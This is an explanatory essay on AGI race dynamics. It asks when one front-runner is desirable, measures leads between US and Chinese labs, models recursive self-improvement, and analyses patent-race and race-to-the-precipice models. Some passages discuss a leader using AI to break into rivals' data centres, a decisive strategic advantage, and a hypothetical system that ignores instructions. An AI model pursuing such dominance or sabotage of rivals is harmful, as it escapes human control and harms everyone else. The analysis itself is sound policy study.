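# One leading AGI project or several: when a single front-runner is desirable and when a lead makes competition futile

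## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Several companies in the United States and China are trying to build it, and the two governments compete for leadership in the field. Public debate is mostly about who will win, and less about whether it would be better to have one developer far ahead of the rest, one developer alone, or several close together. A related question is how far ahead a developer must be before its rivals gain nothing by continuing.

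Being "far ahead" differs from being "alone", and the difference matters when the front-runner wants to pause. Suppose the most advanced developer finds in testing that its newest system ignores instructions in ways nobody can explain, and wants four months to find out why. If no other developer exists, nothing outside the company forces it to end the pause. If it is ten months ahead, it can take the four months and still be in front, but its rivals keep working and its lead shrinks to six months. If several developers are within weeks of each other, it loses first place by pausing, perhaps to a company that never looked for the same fault.

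Which of these worlds we are in depends on whether any rival is close enough to overtake the leader, or could get close enough, and counting developers does not tell us that. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites a count by *The Economist* of 29 independent AI laboratories that researchers founded over two years, with $23 billion raised between them. All 29 could easily exist in a world with one dominant developer. Fewer than 35 per cent had put a commercial product on the market and only a little over half had published any code, so outsiders have little by which to judge most of them.

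### Terms

A project is an organisation, or a group under one command, that trains its own most advanced AI systems. A firm that builds products on somebody else's system is not a project. Cooperation alone does not make several organisations one project. Yildirim (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* that the three companies had been working together on safety for several weeks when OpenAI disclosed it in September 2026. They now plan a joint standards body, without government oversight, which they hope to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They would remain three projects because each would still decide for itself what to train.

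The project in front is the leader, and any project behind it is a follower. The leader's lead can be measured in time or in capability. A lead in time is the number of months a follower needs to reach the leader's current position. A lead in capability is how much more the leader's systems can do now than the follower's. Capability is not really a single number, but suppose it is, and that both projects double it every D months. A lead of L months then makes the leader 2^(L/D) times as capable. A six-month lead is a factor of about 1.4 if capability doubles every twelve months, and a factor of eight if it doubles every two. A constant lead in time can therefore become a very large lead in capability if progress speeds up, as many researchers expect it to once AI systems do much of the work of improving AI.

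Racing means competing by giving up precautions or deliberation to finish before a rival, as when a company drops a month of tests because its rival is about to launch. Companies can also compete without racing, for example by undercutting each other's prices.

The precautions most at stake are alignment work, the research and testing meant to make AI systems reliably act as intended. Testing can reveal failures, as Singh notes, but it cannot prove that none remain. More time is therefore nearly always useful, and nobody can say how much would be enough.

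Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI system, and whoever copies them has the system. A thief would gain the product of perhaps years of work, though not the leader's staff or computers. Any estimate of a lead therefore has to account for the possibility of theft.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every field, which puts it well beyond AGI. The word can now mislead readers of the news because it has a second meaning. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that President Trump officially renamed AI "Super Intelligence" in September 2026. American officials now use "SI" for AI of every kind. When Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that superintelligence was arriving, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* explained that he meant the older,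 technical sense and not the president's. The older sense is the useful one here, since a lead over rivals in ordinary chatbots is very different from a lead in superintelligence.

### One project, but where?

A "single project" means that only one project in a stated area trains the most advanced systems. People who argue about it often don't state the area, so they misunderstand each other.

In the narrowest version, one company outspends or buys its competitors until it is the only frontier developer in its home market. This doesn't require a government decision, though competition law may prevent it. Developers under other governments continue as before.

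In a national or Western project, a government or group of allies puts all frontier AI development in its territory under one command. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers a project of this scope and argues against it, but calls its conclusion very uncertain. State ownership alone would not create such a project. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants AI out of the hands of "oligarchs" because he regards it as a weapon of mass destruction, but a government could own three laboratories and let them compete. The United States did roughly that with nuclear weapons when it set up the Livermore laboratory in 1952 as a rival to Los Alamos.

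A single worldwide project means that nobody else anywhere is training systems at the same level. This would require either a leader able to stop everyone else or an agreement that included at least Washington and Beijing. Those two governments have agreed on little about AI so far. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2026 that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks mentions this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The reported agreement covers how militaries use AI and doesn't settle who may train which systems.

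An argument can be sound at one of these scopes and fail at another. Merging every American developer would end racing between American companies, but it would not directly reduce racing between the United States and China, and might make it worse. Only a worldwide merger would remove all outside rivals, and it would be by far the hardest to achieve.

### Three meanings of "futile"

The claim that a large lead makes competition futile is really three claims.

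Competition can be futile in the sense that the follower cannot catch up. If a project is eighteen months behind and its systems improve no faster than the leader's, it will still be at least eighteen months behind in five years.

Another is that the follower is better off stopping. A company that could win only by skipping its safety tests may prefer to let a careful leader finish, because a disaster would harm the company too.

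The last is that the leader can stop the follower. A leader might use its AI to break into the follower's data centres and ruin each training run.

These need not occur together. Britain and France could not match the American nuclear arsenal, but each still thought its own weapons worth having. Conversely, two projects a few weeks apart could each overtake the other, but each might still do better to stop if the race were dangerous enough and the other project trustworthy enough. A long lead also doesn't guarantee the power to stop others. A leader could be years ahead of a nuclear-armed state and have no safe way to interfere with that state's data centres. And a leader that can stop others has most reason to do so when a follower is catching up, in which case the follower's efforts were not futile until the leader intervened.

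Different evidence bears on each claim. Whether a follower can catch up depends on rates of progress, theft, and whether the leader ever pauses. Whether the follower does better to stop depends on what second place is worth to it and how far it trusts the leader. Whether the leader can stop the follower depends on force, law, and the follower's defences. "Catch up" is also ambiguous. A project that is always eighteen months behind never draws level with the leader, but it does reach AGI, eighteen months late. Arriving late may be quite profitable if the leader has spent the interval selling software, but the follower's AGI may be worth very little if the leader has spent it building something nobody can resist.

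### Where the question came from

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) uses "singleton" to mean a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency could prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and could control the major features of its territory, including taxation. The term is deliberately broad. It covers a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that no one could thwart, and even a moral code, if the code spread everywhere and its followers enforced it well enough.

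A singleton is therefore different from a single AGI project. A singleton could license and supervise twenty projects, and the only AGI project in the world would not be a singleton while governments could still shut it down.

Bostrom described a route that links the two ideas. An agency might gain a decisive lead through a breakthrough in artificial intelligence or in molecular nanotechnology (building things atom by atom, which in 2005 he saw as a comparable source of power), and then use its superiority to keep others from catching up. Competition is then futile in the sense that the leader can stop the follower. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton, and he saw arguments for and against one. A singleton could end arms races and solve other coordination problems that may have no solution among many independent powers. But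 a bad one would drag down a whole civilisation, with no healthier neighbour to overtake it, intervene, or take in its emigrants. If one state seized a decisive advantage and used it to build a singleton, the result could also be extreme inequality, whereas a singleton that people had set up beforehand might have shared the gains more fairly.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) asked whether one AI project could win a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough to let its holder impose its will on all its rivals combined. Ten years later, the question had entered US policy debate. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his essays *Situational Awareness* that the US government would end up with its own AGI project. That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended an AGI programme modelled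 on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that produced the first atomic bombs.

Bostrom wanted to know what kind of authority could end arms races, whereas the commission wanted a single national effort in order to win one. Both envision one body in charge, but their purposes are nearly opposite, so an argument for one is not necessarily an argument for the other. The comparison with the bomb is also disputed. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

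### The field at the end of 2026

Several developers are now close together at the front, and which one leads depends on the measure. In October, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places in a new version of the composite index published by Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI systems, with Google next. A month later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led that index only at its maximum setting, and the top systems tied at a more reasonable one, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Meanwhile, IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) records that visitors to Arena, a site where people compare answers without knowing which system wrote them, put three Google systems first overall and an Anthropic one first for front-end web coding. The government has not pushed these companies to combine. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety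 Accord* (2026) reports that the accord six firms signed with Trump in September is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The task force Trump named to lead the effort has no statutory authority, according to Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Its meeting with the signatories on 3 December produced an end-of-year deadline for each company to have an external auditor, and an aim for each to have a board committee to review compliance by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). No two frontier developers have merged. The large merger under discussion would join SpaceX, which makes the Grok models, to the car maker Tesla, and Barbarino's *SpaceX, Tesla Eye December Merger Deal, And More Rumors* (2026) expected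 a Democratic Congress to scrutinize it more closely.

### Time gained or time lost

People who worry equally about unsafe AI can still disagree about whether they want a clear leader. A lead may give the leading project more time for careful alignment work, but the effort that creates the lead may bring AGI sooner and leave everyone with less time.

Some invented numbers show the conflict. Suppose the leader is on course to reach AGI in 36 months and its nearest follower in 42. The leader can delay up to six months for the sake of caution before it loses first place. If a merger or a burst of government money then moves the leader's date up to month 24, while the follower stays at 42, the leader can delay up to eighteen months. If it uses all eighteen, it finishes in month 42, the same as if it had used its full six-month lead without the speedup, but it has three times as long to study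 a nearly finished system. If it uses none of them, AGI arrives a year earlier. And if the follower is alarmed and speeds up too, to month 30, the lead is back to six months and both projects have a year less before they reach AGI.

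## How large leads are and whether they last

Whether a four-month lead puts the leader out of reach depends on how much its systems improve in four months. By the formula given earlier, the lead makes the leader's systems 2 times as capable as the follower's if capability doubles every four months, and 16 times as capable if it doubles every month. The follower is four months behind in both cases, but it is only somewhat weaker in the first and far too weak to compete in the second.

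Capability has no natural unit, so a real doubling time has to be based on something measurable, such as algorithmic efficiency. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines this by the computing power a developer needs to train a system to a given level. If the requirement halves, efficiency has doubled. The main estimates the paper collects range from a threefold gain every year for the first stage of training to a tenfold gain for the whole process, though one study finds first-stage gains of only 2.5 times a year for the largest systems and 1.5 for small ones. At three to ten times a year, a follower could cancel a four-month lead in algorithms by putting 1.4 to 2.2 times as much computing power into its next system, which is expensive, but rich companies can afford it. If efficiency doubled every month, the follower would need sixteen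 times as much computing power, and it probably couldn't get the chips in time at any price.

### What the tests show

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many standard tests (benchmarks) into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for about a year, as The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports, and no model has come close since. OpenAI's o1 led for just over three months. Between February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4, and June 2026, the lead changed 17 times, and the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks.

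These periods measure how long each model led, and a company's new model can overtake its old one. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro passed its GPT-5.4 Pro seven weeks after the older model came out. The periods also depend on release dates, since a laboratory may have had a system for months before releasing it. Still, this record gives the top few companies no reason to conclude that catching up is impossible.

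Most measurements of followers further back concern open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the world's leading model was not significantly better. That date was four months earlier on average. Their test favours the follower, because it counts an open model as level if it scores higher in at least 5 per cent of statistical resamples. When they required a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months. The average gap in capability was eight points on the index, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 11. Eight points is also roughly the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The same data can therefore be used to describe open models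 as four months, six months or one OpenAI generation behind.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), similarly found that open-weight models trailed the frontier in hacking skills by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February. AISI also tested the models in a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In that test, GLM-5.2 only matched Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests, and warns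 against applying any of these findings to skills other than cyber.

A model can be only a few months behind and still be much less capable than the leaders. GLM-5.2 was four months behind the February models, but those were no longer near the front, because in April Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had ever seen. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found the same pattern in June on Artificial Analysis's general index, where GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, while Claude Fable 5 scored 60. Moonshot, another Chinese company, then released Kimi K3, which British and American government testers examined together. It beat GLM-5.2 but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier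 US models by a wide margin*.

It is unclear whether followers are catching up. AISI's cyber lag has narrowed, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the general gap had shrunk over two years to between four and eight months. But Epoch's estimate has risen to four months, from an average of three between January 2023 and October 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also shows the best closed model's lead over the best open one growing from 0.5 per cent in August 2024 to 3.3 per cent in March 2026. These changes are small compared with the differences between methods, so I would not base a forecast on any of them.

 

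The same figures also give a rough estimate of the gap between the United States and China, because the leading open models are Chinese and the leading closed ones American. China's closed models do not change this estimate much. In Epoch's data, Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 149.1, below the 151.6 of Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6. Stanford HAI reports Arena scores for March 2026 of 1,503 for Anthropic, 1,449 for Alibaba and 1,424 for DeepSeek. If Arena points work like chess ratings, people would prefer Anthropic's answer to Alibaba's about 58 per cent of the time. A gap that users barely notice in conversation can be wide in writing exploits, so a claim that China is N months behind should specify the skill.

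### What a public score leaves out

Developers can tune a model for tests that everyone can see. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public and private benchmarks and found that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Applying that correction to Epoch's four-month estimate would give a gap of nearly eight months. The correction may be too large, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host makes a model look worse than it is. The gap on a single test can also differ from the average. Open models trailed by about seven months on reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

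Unreleased systems are a bigger problem for measuring leads. Edwards and Emberson point out that leading closed laboratories sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. If a leader holds back a model for three months and its follower releases a comparable one as soon as it is ready, a public lag of four months means a real lag of seven. Outsiders can't correct for this without knowing what each company has in-house.

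Scores are also a poor guide to computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs. The rest went into experiments and other training that never reached a public product. A follower can therefore match the leader's product and still have far less capacity to find the next improvement. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored 148.2 on Epoch's index, within the margin of error of the 150 that GPT-5 had scored the previous August. Epoch estimates that training GPT-5 took about eleven times as much computing power, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. If algorithmic efficiency grows three- to tenfold a year, nearly six months of progress explains a factor of 1.7 to 3. The remaining factor of roughly four to seven could be due to an error in the estimate, tuning for public tests, or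 what Moonshot learned from its rivals' work.

### When a lead widens by itself

So far the doubling time has been constant. If AI systems do more of the work of improving AI, it may shrink as they get better, and a simple growth equation shows what that would do to a lead:

dA/dt = aA^p

A is a project's capability, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and a is a constant that sets the general pace. The exponent p measures how strongly capability feeds back into progress. When A rises by 1 per cent, dA/dt rises by about p per cent. Suppose the follower obeys the same equation with the same a, but started later.

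If p is below 1, the ratio between the two shrinks towards 1. With p = 0, capability rises by the same amount every year. If each gains 1 a year, a leader at 10 and a follower at 9 reach 20 and 19 after ten years, so the follower has gone from 90 to 95 per cent of the leader's level. At p = 1, growth is exponential and the ratio stays constant. Above 1, the ratio grows without limit. The table shows a leader that starts at 1 and a follower 0.1 year (about five weeks) behind it, with p = 2 and a = 1 per year.

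| Years elapsed | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 9.1 | 11 |

The lead in time is five weeks in every row. The leader's capability is 1/(1 − t) and the follower's is 1/(1.1 − t), so the leader's would become infinite after exactly one year. In reality, growth would slow before capability became infinite, because computing power runs short and experiments take time.

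Suppose the capability curve goes flat at 100. The leader reaches that level after 0.99 years, when it is eleven times as capable as its follower, and the follower reaches it five weeks later. In all, the leader is at least twice as capable for a little over nine weeks. A follower that cannot catch up while the curve is steep will catch up once it flattens, unless the leader has used those weeks to stop it.

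Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an essay from before GPT-5, argues that a lead is decisive only in the extreme case, where a country six months ahead develops fusion power and starships overnight. Otherwise, it compares AI to the stealth bomber, where the country behind has slightly worse machines for a while, then steals the technology and catches up. That seems right about most technologies, and about AI at its present speed. But the table shows an intermediate case, in which the ratio takes most of a year to reach 2 and nine weeks of large advantage follow.

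The two projects can have different values of a, which depends on staff and computing power. At p = 1, a follower with any advantage in speed eventually catches up. If it improves 25 per cent faster than the leader, it closes a four-month gap in sixteen months. At p = 2, a speed advantage may not be enough. A follower with half the leader's capability needs more than twice the leader's a to catch up before growth slows. A company that plans to catch up later by outspending the leader is betting that p will stay low.

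### Is AI research speeding itself up?

An intelligence explosion is rapid, accelerating AI progress caused by AI systems improving AI. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause one. Cunningham and colleagues show that it need not, even if AI can do all the research, because good ideas may become harder to find faster than AI becomes better at finding them. In their model, progress keeps accelerating without extra staff or computing power only if a 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the speed of further gains by more than 1 per cent.

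Their rough calibration multiplies three quantities. The first is the return on research effort, which is about 1 because effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. The second is the effect of efficiency on capability. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to Epoch's index. The third, and least certain, is how much each point on the index raises the productivity of AI research. Acceleration can sustain itself only if each point raises productivity by at least 15 per cent, and they estimate that the increase has been about 9 per cent since coding agents arrived. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough", though apparently getting stronger.

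The margin is less secure than it looks because the calibration uses the lowest of the main estimates of algorithmic progress, a tripling each year. If the same formula uses the tenfold estimate, with research effort still growing threefold, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent the economists estimate. But research effort may also have grown faster, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. In a note for METR (2026), a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, two of the economists wrote that they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

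Even if p is below 1, today's leads may last, because the equation holds staff and computing power fixed and both are growing quickly. If a follower gets the same resources at the same time as the leader, the ratio between them will move toward 1. A follower whose budget also lags the leader's by four months will stay about as far behind as it is now.

The laboratories' figures show AI doing much more of the work, but they are poor measures of p. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* notes that AI systems went from reproducing about 20 per cent of the published results in one benchmark in 2024 to nearly all of them fifteen months later. The company also reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates from this that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's effective output, if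 each line of code is as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree. In surveys, technical workers estimated their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times and Anthropic's staff estimated theirs at about four times, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* warns that people answer such questions unreliably.

In August, Anthropic did not believe that its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). This is compatible with Kwa's figure, because the pace of research depends on more than researchers. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people at Anthropic now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it. Cunningham and colleagues describe the general problem. If two necessary steps each account for half the cost of training and AI makes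 one of them almost free, overall efficiency only doubles, and further progress depends on improving the other step. They call the result a growth spurt. A leader in a growth spurt pulls ahead for a while, and the follower draws closer when it ends.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy in which AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. In the simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years. Halperin also helped produce the 9 per cent estimate. The two results do not conflict, because the estimate describes research as it is now, while the simulation assumes that people no longer do software research.

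The significance of a lead depends on how much progress such an explosion would compress into a short time. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought estimated a probability of about 60 per cent that an explosion in AI software would fit more than three years of progress into one, and about 20 per cent that it would fit in more than ten. These estimates are judgements about inputs nobody has measured well. If three years of progress did fit into one, a four-month lead would be equivalent to a one-year lead now. If ten years did, it would be equivalent to a lead of more than three years.

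Whether a lead lasts also depends on what AI is improving. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, distinguish a feedback loop in which AI improves software from slower loops in which it also improves chip technology and chip production. Software can improve inside one company's data centres, so its rivals get no share of the gain. An intelligence explosion that needs new chips and factories would involve many countries and industries, and some of the suppliers would also sell to the follower.

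### How followers catch up

The growth equation leaves out everything a follower learns from the leader. The easiest thing to learn is that an approach works. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and every rival could see that the approach paid off. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* points out that R1 did not fully catch up, but it followed much faster than the open models that reproduced GPT-4, which took more than a year. DeepSeek also published R1's weights and an account of how it had trained the model, which saved later followers much of the work of finding a method.

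Knowledge also spreads when people change employers. After Llama 4 disappointed in 2025, Meta started again that summer with a new laboratory and recruited heavily from its competitors. By April 2026 its Muse Spark model scored 155.1 on Epoch's index, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6 two months earlier. Meta also had enormous sums to spend on chips, so the new staff were only part of the reason it caught up. Followers can raise money fairly easily, because investors fund most of what laboratories spend and back newcomers as well as leaders.

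A developer can also ask a rival's model a huge number of questions and train its own system on the answers, a technique known as distillation. This is much cheaper than discovering the same skills independently, but it transfers only what the answers contain. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so weak at exploits. American companies restrict answers about cyberattacks, so Moonshot may have had little to copy.

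Copying tends to produce a steady lag because the follower gains more from it the further behind it is. Suppose the leader doubles its capability three times a year and the follower would do so twice on its own. Suppose also that copying gives the follower one extra doubling a year for each doubling it is behind. The gap settles at one doubling, or four months, because at that distance the follower also improves by three doublings a year. The follower then stays close behind without catching up, which is roughly how open models have behaved. If the leader hides its work and copying becomes half as effective, the gap settles at two doublings. If the leader instead automates its research and reaches twelve doublings a year, while the follower's own pace and its original rate of copying stay the same, the gap grows toward ten doublings, a factor of about a thousand.

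Copying may speed up when research does, contrary to what the last case assumes, because a follower can use its own AI systems to study the leader's products, reconstruct its methods and run experiments. But hiring still takes months, and a follower cannot distil a model that the leader has never released.

Theft is faster, since it can let a follower catch up in a day, but the thief still needs computers to improve the system further. In the p = 2 example, suppose the follower steals the leader's system after 0.9 years, when the leader is at 10, but then improves only half as fast as the leader would at the same level because it has fewer chips. After 0.99 years, the leader is at 100 and the thief is at about 18. The theft has cut the leader's advantage from a factor of 11 to 5.5, and the thief would have to steal again to stay close.

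A leader can prevent rivals from distilling its best systems, and prevent much of the imitation, by keeping those systems inside the company. But it then loses sales that help pay for its computing power, and investors have less evidence to judge it by. A company that depends on subscriptions could not do this for long, but one with very patient investors or government support might.

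## When a follower does better to stop racing

A follower that could still catch up may do better not to try. Trying costs money and, if the follower drops precautions to move faster, raises the risk of a disaster. Economists worked out the financial side in the 1980s by studying patent races, in which the first firm to invent something gets the patent and the others have wasted their money. In 2013, three researchers at Oxford added the risk of disaster to the analysis.

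### When a small lead is enough

Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that a firm slightly behind in a patent race may do better to quit at once, even though it could still win by luck. In their simplest model, two firms have the same running costs, and a firm's chance of making the discovery rises with the time it has spent on research. One firm starts slightly earlier. Either firm would expect a profit alone, but both would expect a loss if both kept going to the end.

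A hypothetical example shows why the follower gives up. Suppose the patent is worth 100, each firm must spend 60 to finish the race, and the leader, which started earlier, has a 51 per cent chance of winning. If neither quits, the leader can expect to lose 9 and the follower 11. But money already spent doesn't affect the decision to continue. Once each firm has only 50 left to spend, the leader can expect to gain 1 by continuing, and the follower to lose 1. From then on the leader will stay, so the follower will leave. Both can foresee this at the start, so the follower never enters, even though it would have had a 49 per cent chance of winning.

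This depends on the prize being too small to support two competitors. If the patent were worth 200, the follower's 49 per cent chance of winning would be worth 98, well above the cost of 60, so the follower would keep going unless its chance fell below 30 per cent. Anyone who expects AGI to transform the economy probably thinks the prize is big enough for several competitors, so a lead of a few weeks should not drive many of them out.

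The follower must also have no way to overtake the leader. It has one in a second model by Fudenberg and colleagues, where a firm must make a preliminary discovery before it can develop the product. An inexperienced firm may get lucky and make that discovery first, and the old leader may then quit instead. In AI, a new training method might be such a discovery, but rivals can follow quickly, as DeepSeek did with reasoning models, so it might not discourage them for long.

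Secrecy can also keep a follower in the race. In a third model, luck plays no part. In each period a firm can stay where it is or advance by one or two steps, and two steps cost more than twice as much as one. It learns what its rival did only when the period is over. A follower one step behind can draw level by taking two steps unseen while the leader takes one, so it sometimes tries, and the leader sometimes takes two steps to prevent it. A follower two steps behind would still be behind when the leader noticed, so it quits, and the leader continues one step at a time. If a period lasts three months and the leader normally takes one step in each, a follower three months behind may keep trying, but one six months behind will not. A shorter delay shrinks the gap that a follower will try to close, and if firms could watch each other continuously, any lead would make the follower quit. A more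 valuable patent makes firms compete harder when they are close, but a follower two steps behind still quits.

On this reasoning, secrecy about unreleased AI systems encourages followers, because it gives them some chance of drawing level before the leader reacts.

In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, Harris and Vickers (1985) found that the outcome depends not only on how far each competitor is from the finish but also on how much it values the prize, how impatient it is, and how efficiently it makes progress. A government that believes defeat would end its independence might therefore outlast a company that is ahead of it but only wants a return on its investment. They also found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers 1987) adds technological uncertainty, which makes the race less one-sided. In its main model,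 the leader makes more effort than the follower, and effort falls as the gap widens, but a widening lead need not end the race.

### What people do when they fall behind

Laboratory experiments suggest that people are slower to give up than the theory predicts. In *Racing with uncertainty*, Zizzo (2002) had volunteers compete in the multi-stage race that Harris and Vickers described in 1987, choosing how much to invest as the race went on. Leaders did not invest more than followers, except perhaps when the followers were far behind, and the races did not turn into monopolies as the gap widened. Players who were level invested more near the end, but investment rose with progress in general, so being level may not have been the cause.

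Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, had 94 people compete in pairs in a version of the race with delayed information, for a total of 470 races. A player needed 16 points to win the prize of five Canadian dollars, and could buy one or two points each round. If both players bought points in the same round, each received a free point, to represent what firms learn from each other. Players who started two or four points ahead won about 95 per cent of the time.

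In theory, a player who starts that far behind should buy nothing. In practice, players who were behind bought an average of 0.84 points a round in the longer races and 0.96 in the shorter ones, compared with about 1.5 for leaders. Some of these followers were only one point behind, where the theory allows for a sprint, but many had almost no chance of winning. The gap in effort between leaders and followers grew in the second half of most sessions, so experience probably taught some people to give up, but AGI developers won't have repeated races to learn from.

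People lose little by continuing to play for five dollars, so these results don't show that a company would spend billions on a hopeless race. But they suggest that being behind isn't enough to make people stop. Meta, for example, kept competing after Llama 4 disappointed.

Followers may also become more reckless before they quit. *Hail Mary Pass* (2023) models a contest in which each competitor can make steady progress or gamble. In the model, the follower drops out if the leader gets far enough ahead. Before that point it gambles, however poor the average return, because steady progress would leave it behind. A company about to fall out of the AGI race might gamble by launching a system it had hardly tested. A lead nearly large enough to make the follower give up could therefore be more dangerous than a smaller one.

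### Adding the risk of disaster

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which the winner may cause a disaster for everyone, so a team has a reason to stand aside even if competing requires no investment. In a patent race, by contrast, a firm that loses is out only the money it invested.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability c, which is equally likely to be any number between 0 and μ. Each also chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions lower it, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s, and otherwise there is a disaster.

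A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, no matter who caused it. If another team succeeds, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity, from 0 to 1. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When μ is close to 0, the teams are nearly equal in capability and the most reckless one wins. When μ is large, a skilled team can take every precaution and still beat an unskilled team that takes none.

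Now suppose that everybody knows everybody's capability. The leader is ahead of the best follower by Δ and has chosen safety level s. To overtake, the follower must set its own safety just below s − Δ, and its AI then succeeds with a probability of about s − Δ, which is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability s, so the follower can expect s(1 − e). It does better to stand aside, or at least no worse, when

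s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader therefore picks s = Δ/e, the highest safety level that doesn't tempt the follower to undercut it. Once Δ reaches e, the leader can be completely safe. Until then, the risk of disaster is 1 − Δ/e, and the table gives some values.

| Lead (Δ) | Risk if e = 1 | Risk if e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% |
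| 1 | 0% | 0% |

Here Δ is a lead in capability, measured in the same units as safety. If full precautions would delay any team by T months, a lead of L months is equivalent to Δ = L/T, and the leader can take full precautions if L is at least e times T. If full precautions cause a one-year delay, the leader needs a lead of twelve months when e = 1 and six months when e = 0.5. With a four-month lead, the risk would be 67 per cent in the first case and 33 per cent in the second.

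The follower stops racing in every row of the table, including the one with a 90 per cent risk of disaster. When Δ = 0.1 and e = 1, the leader has given up nine-tenths of its safety. The follower could catch up only by giving up all of its own, which would make disaster certain. A follower's decision to quit does not prove that the race is safe, because the leader may have cut so many precautions that no rival could gain by cutting more.

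### More teams and more information

The average lead shrinks as the number of teams grows. If n teams have random capabilities between 0 and μ, the average gap between the best and the second best is μ/(n + 1). With μ = 1, that is one-third for two teams and one-sixth for five. At e = 1 the average risk is therefore 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five.

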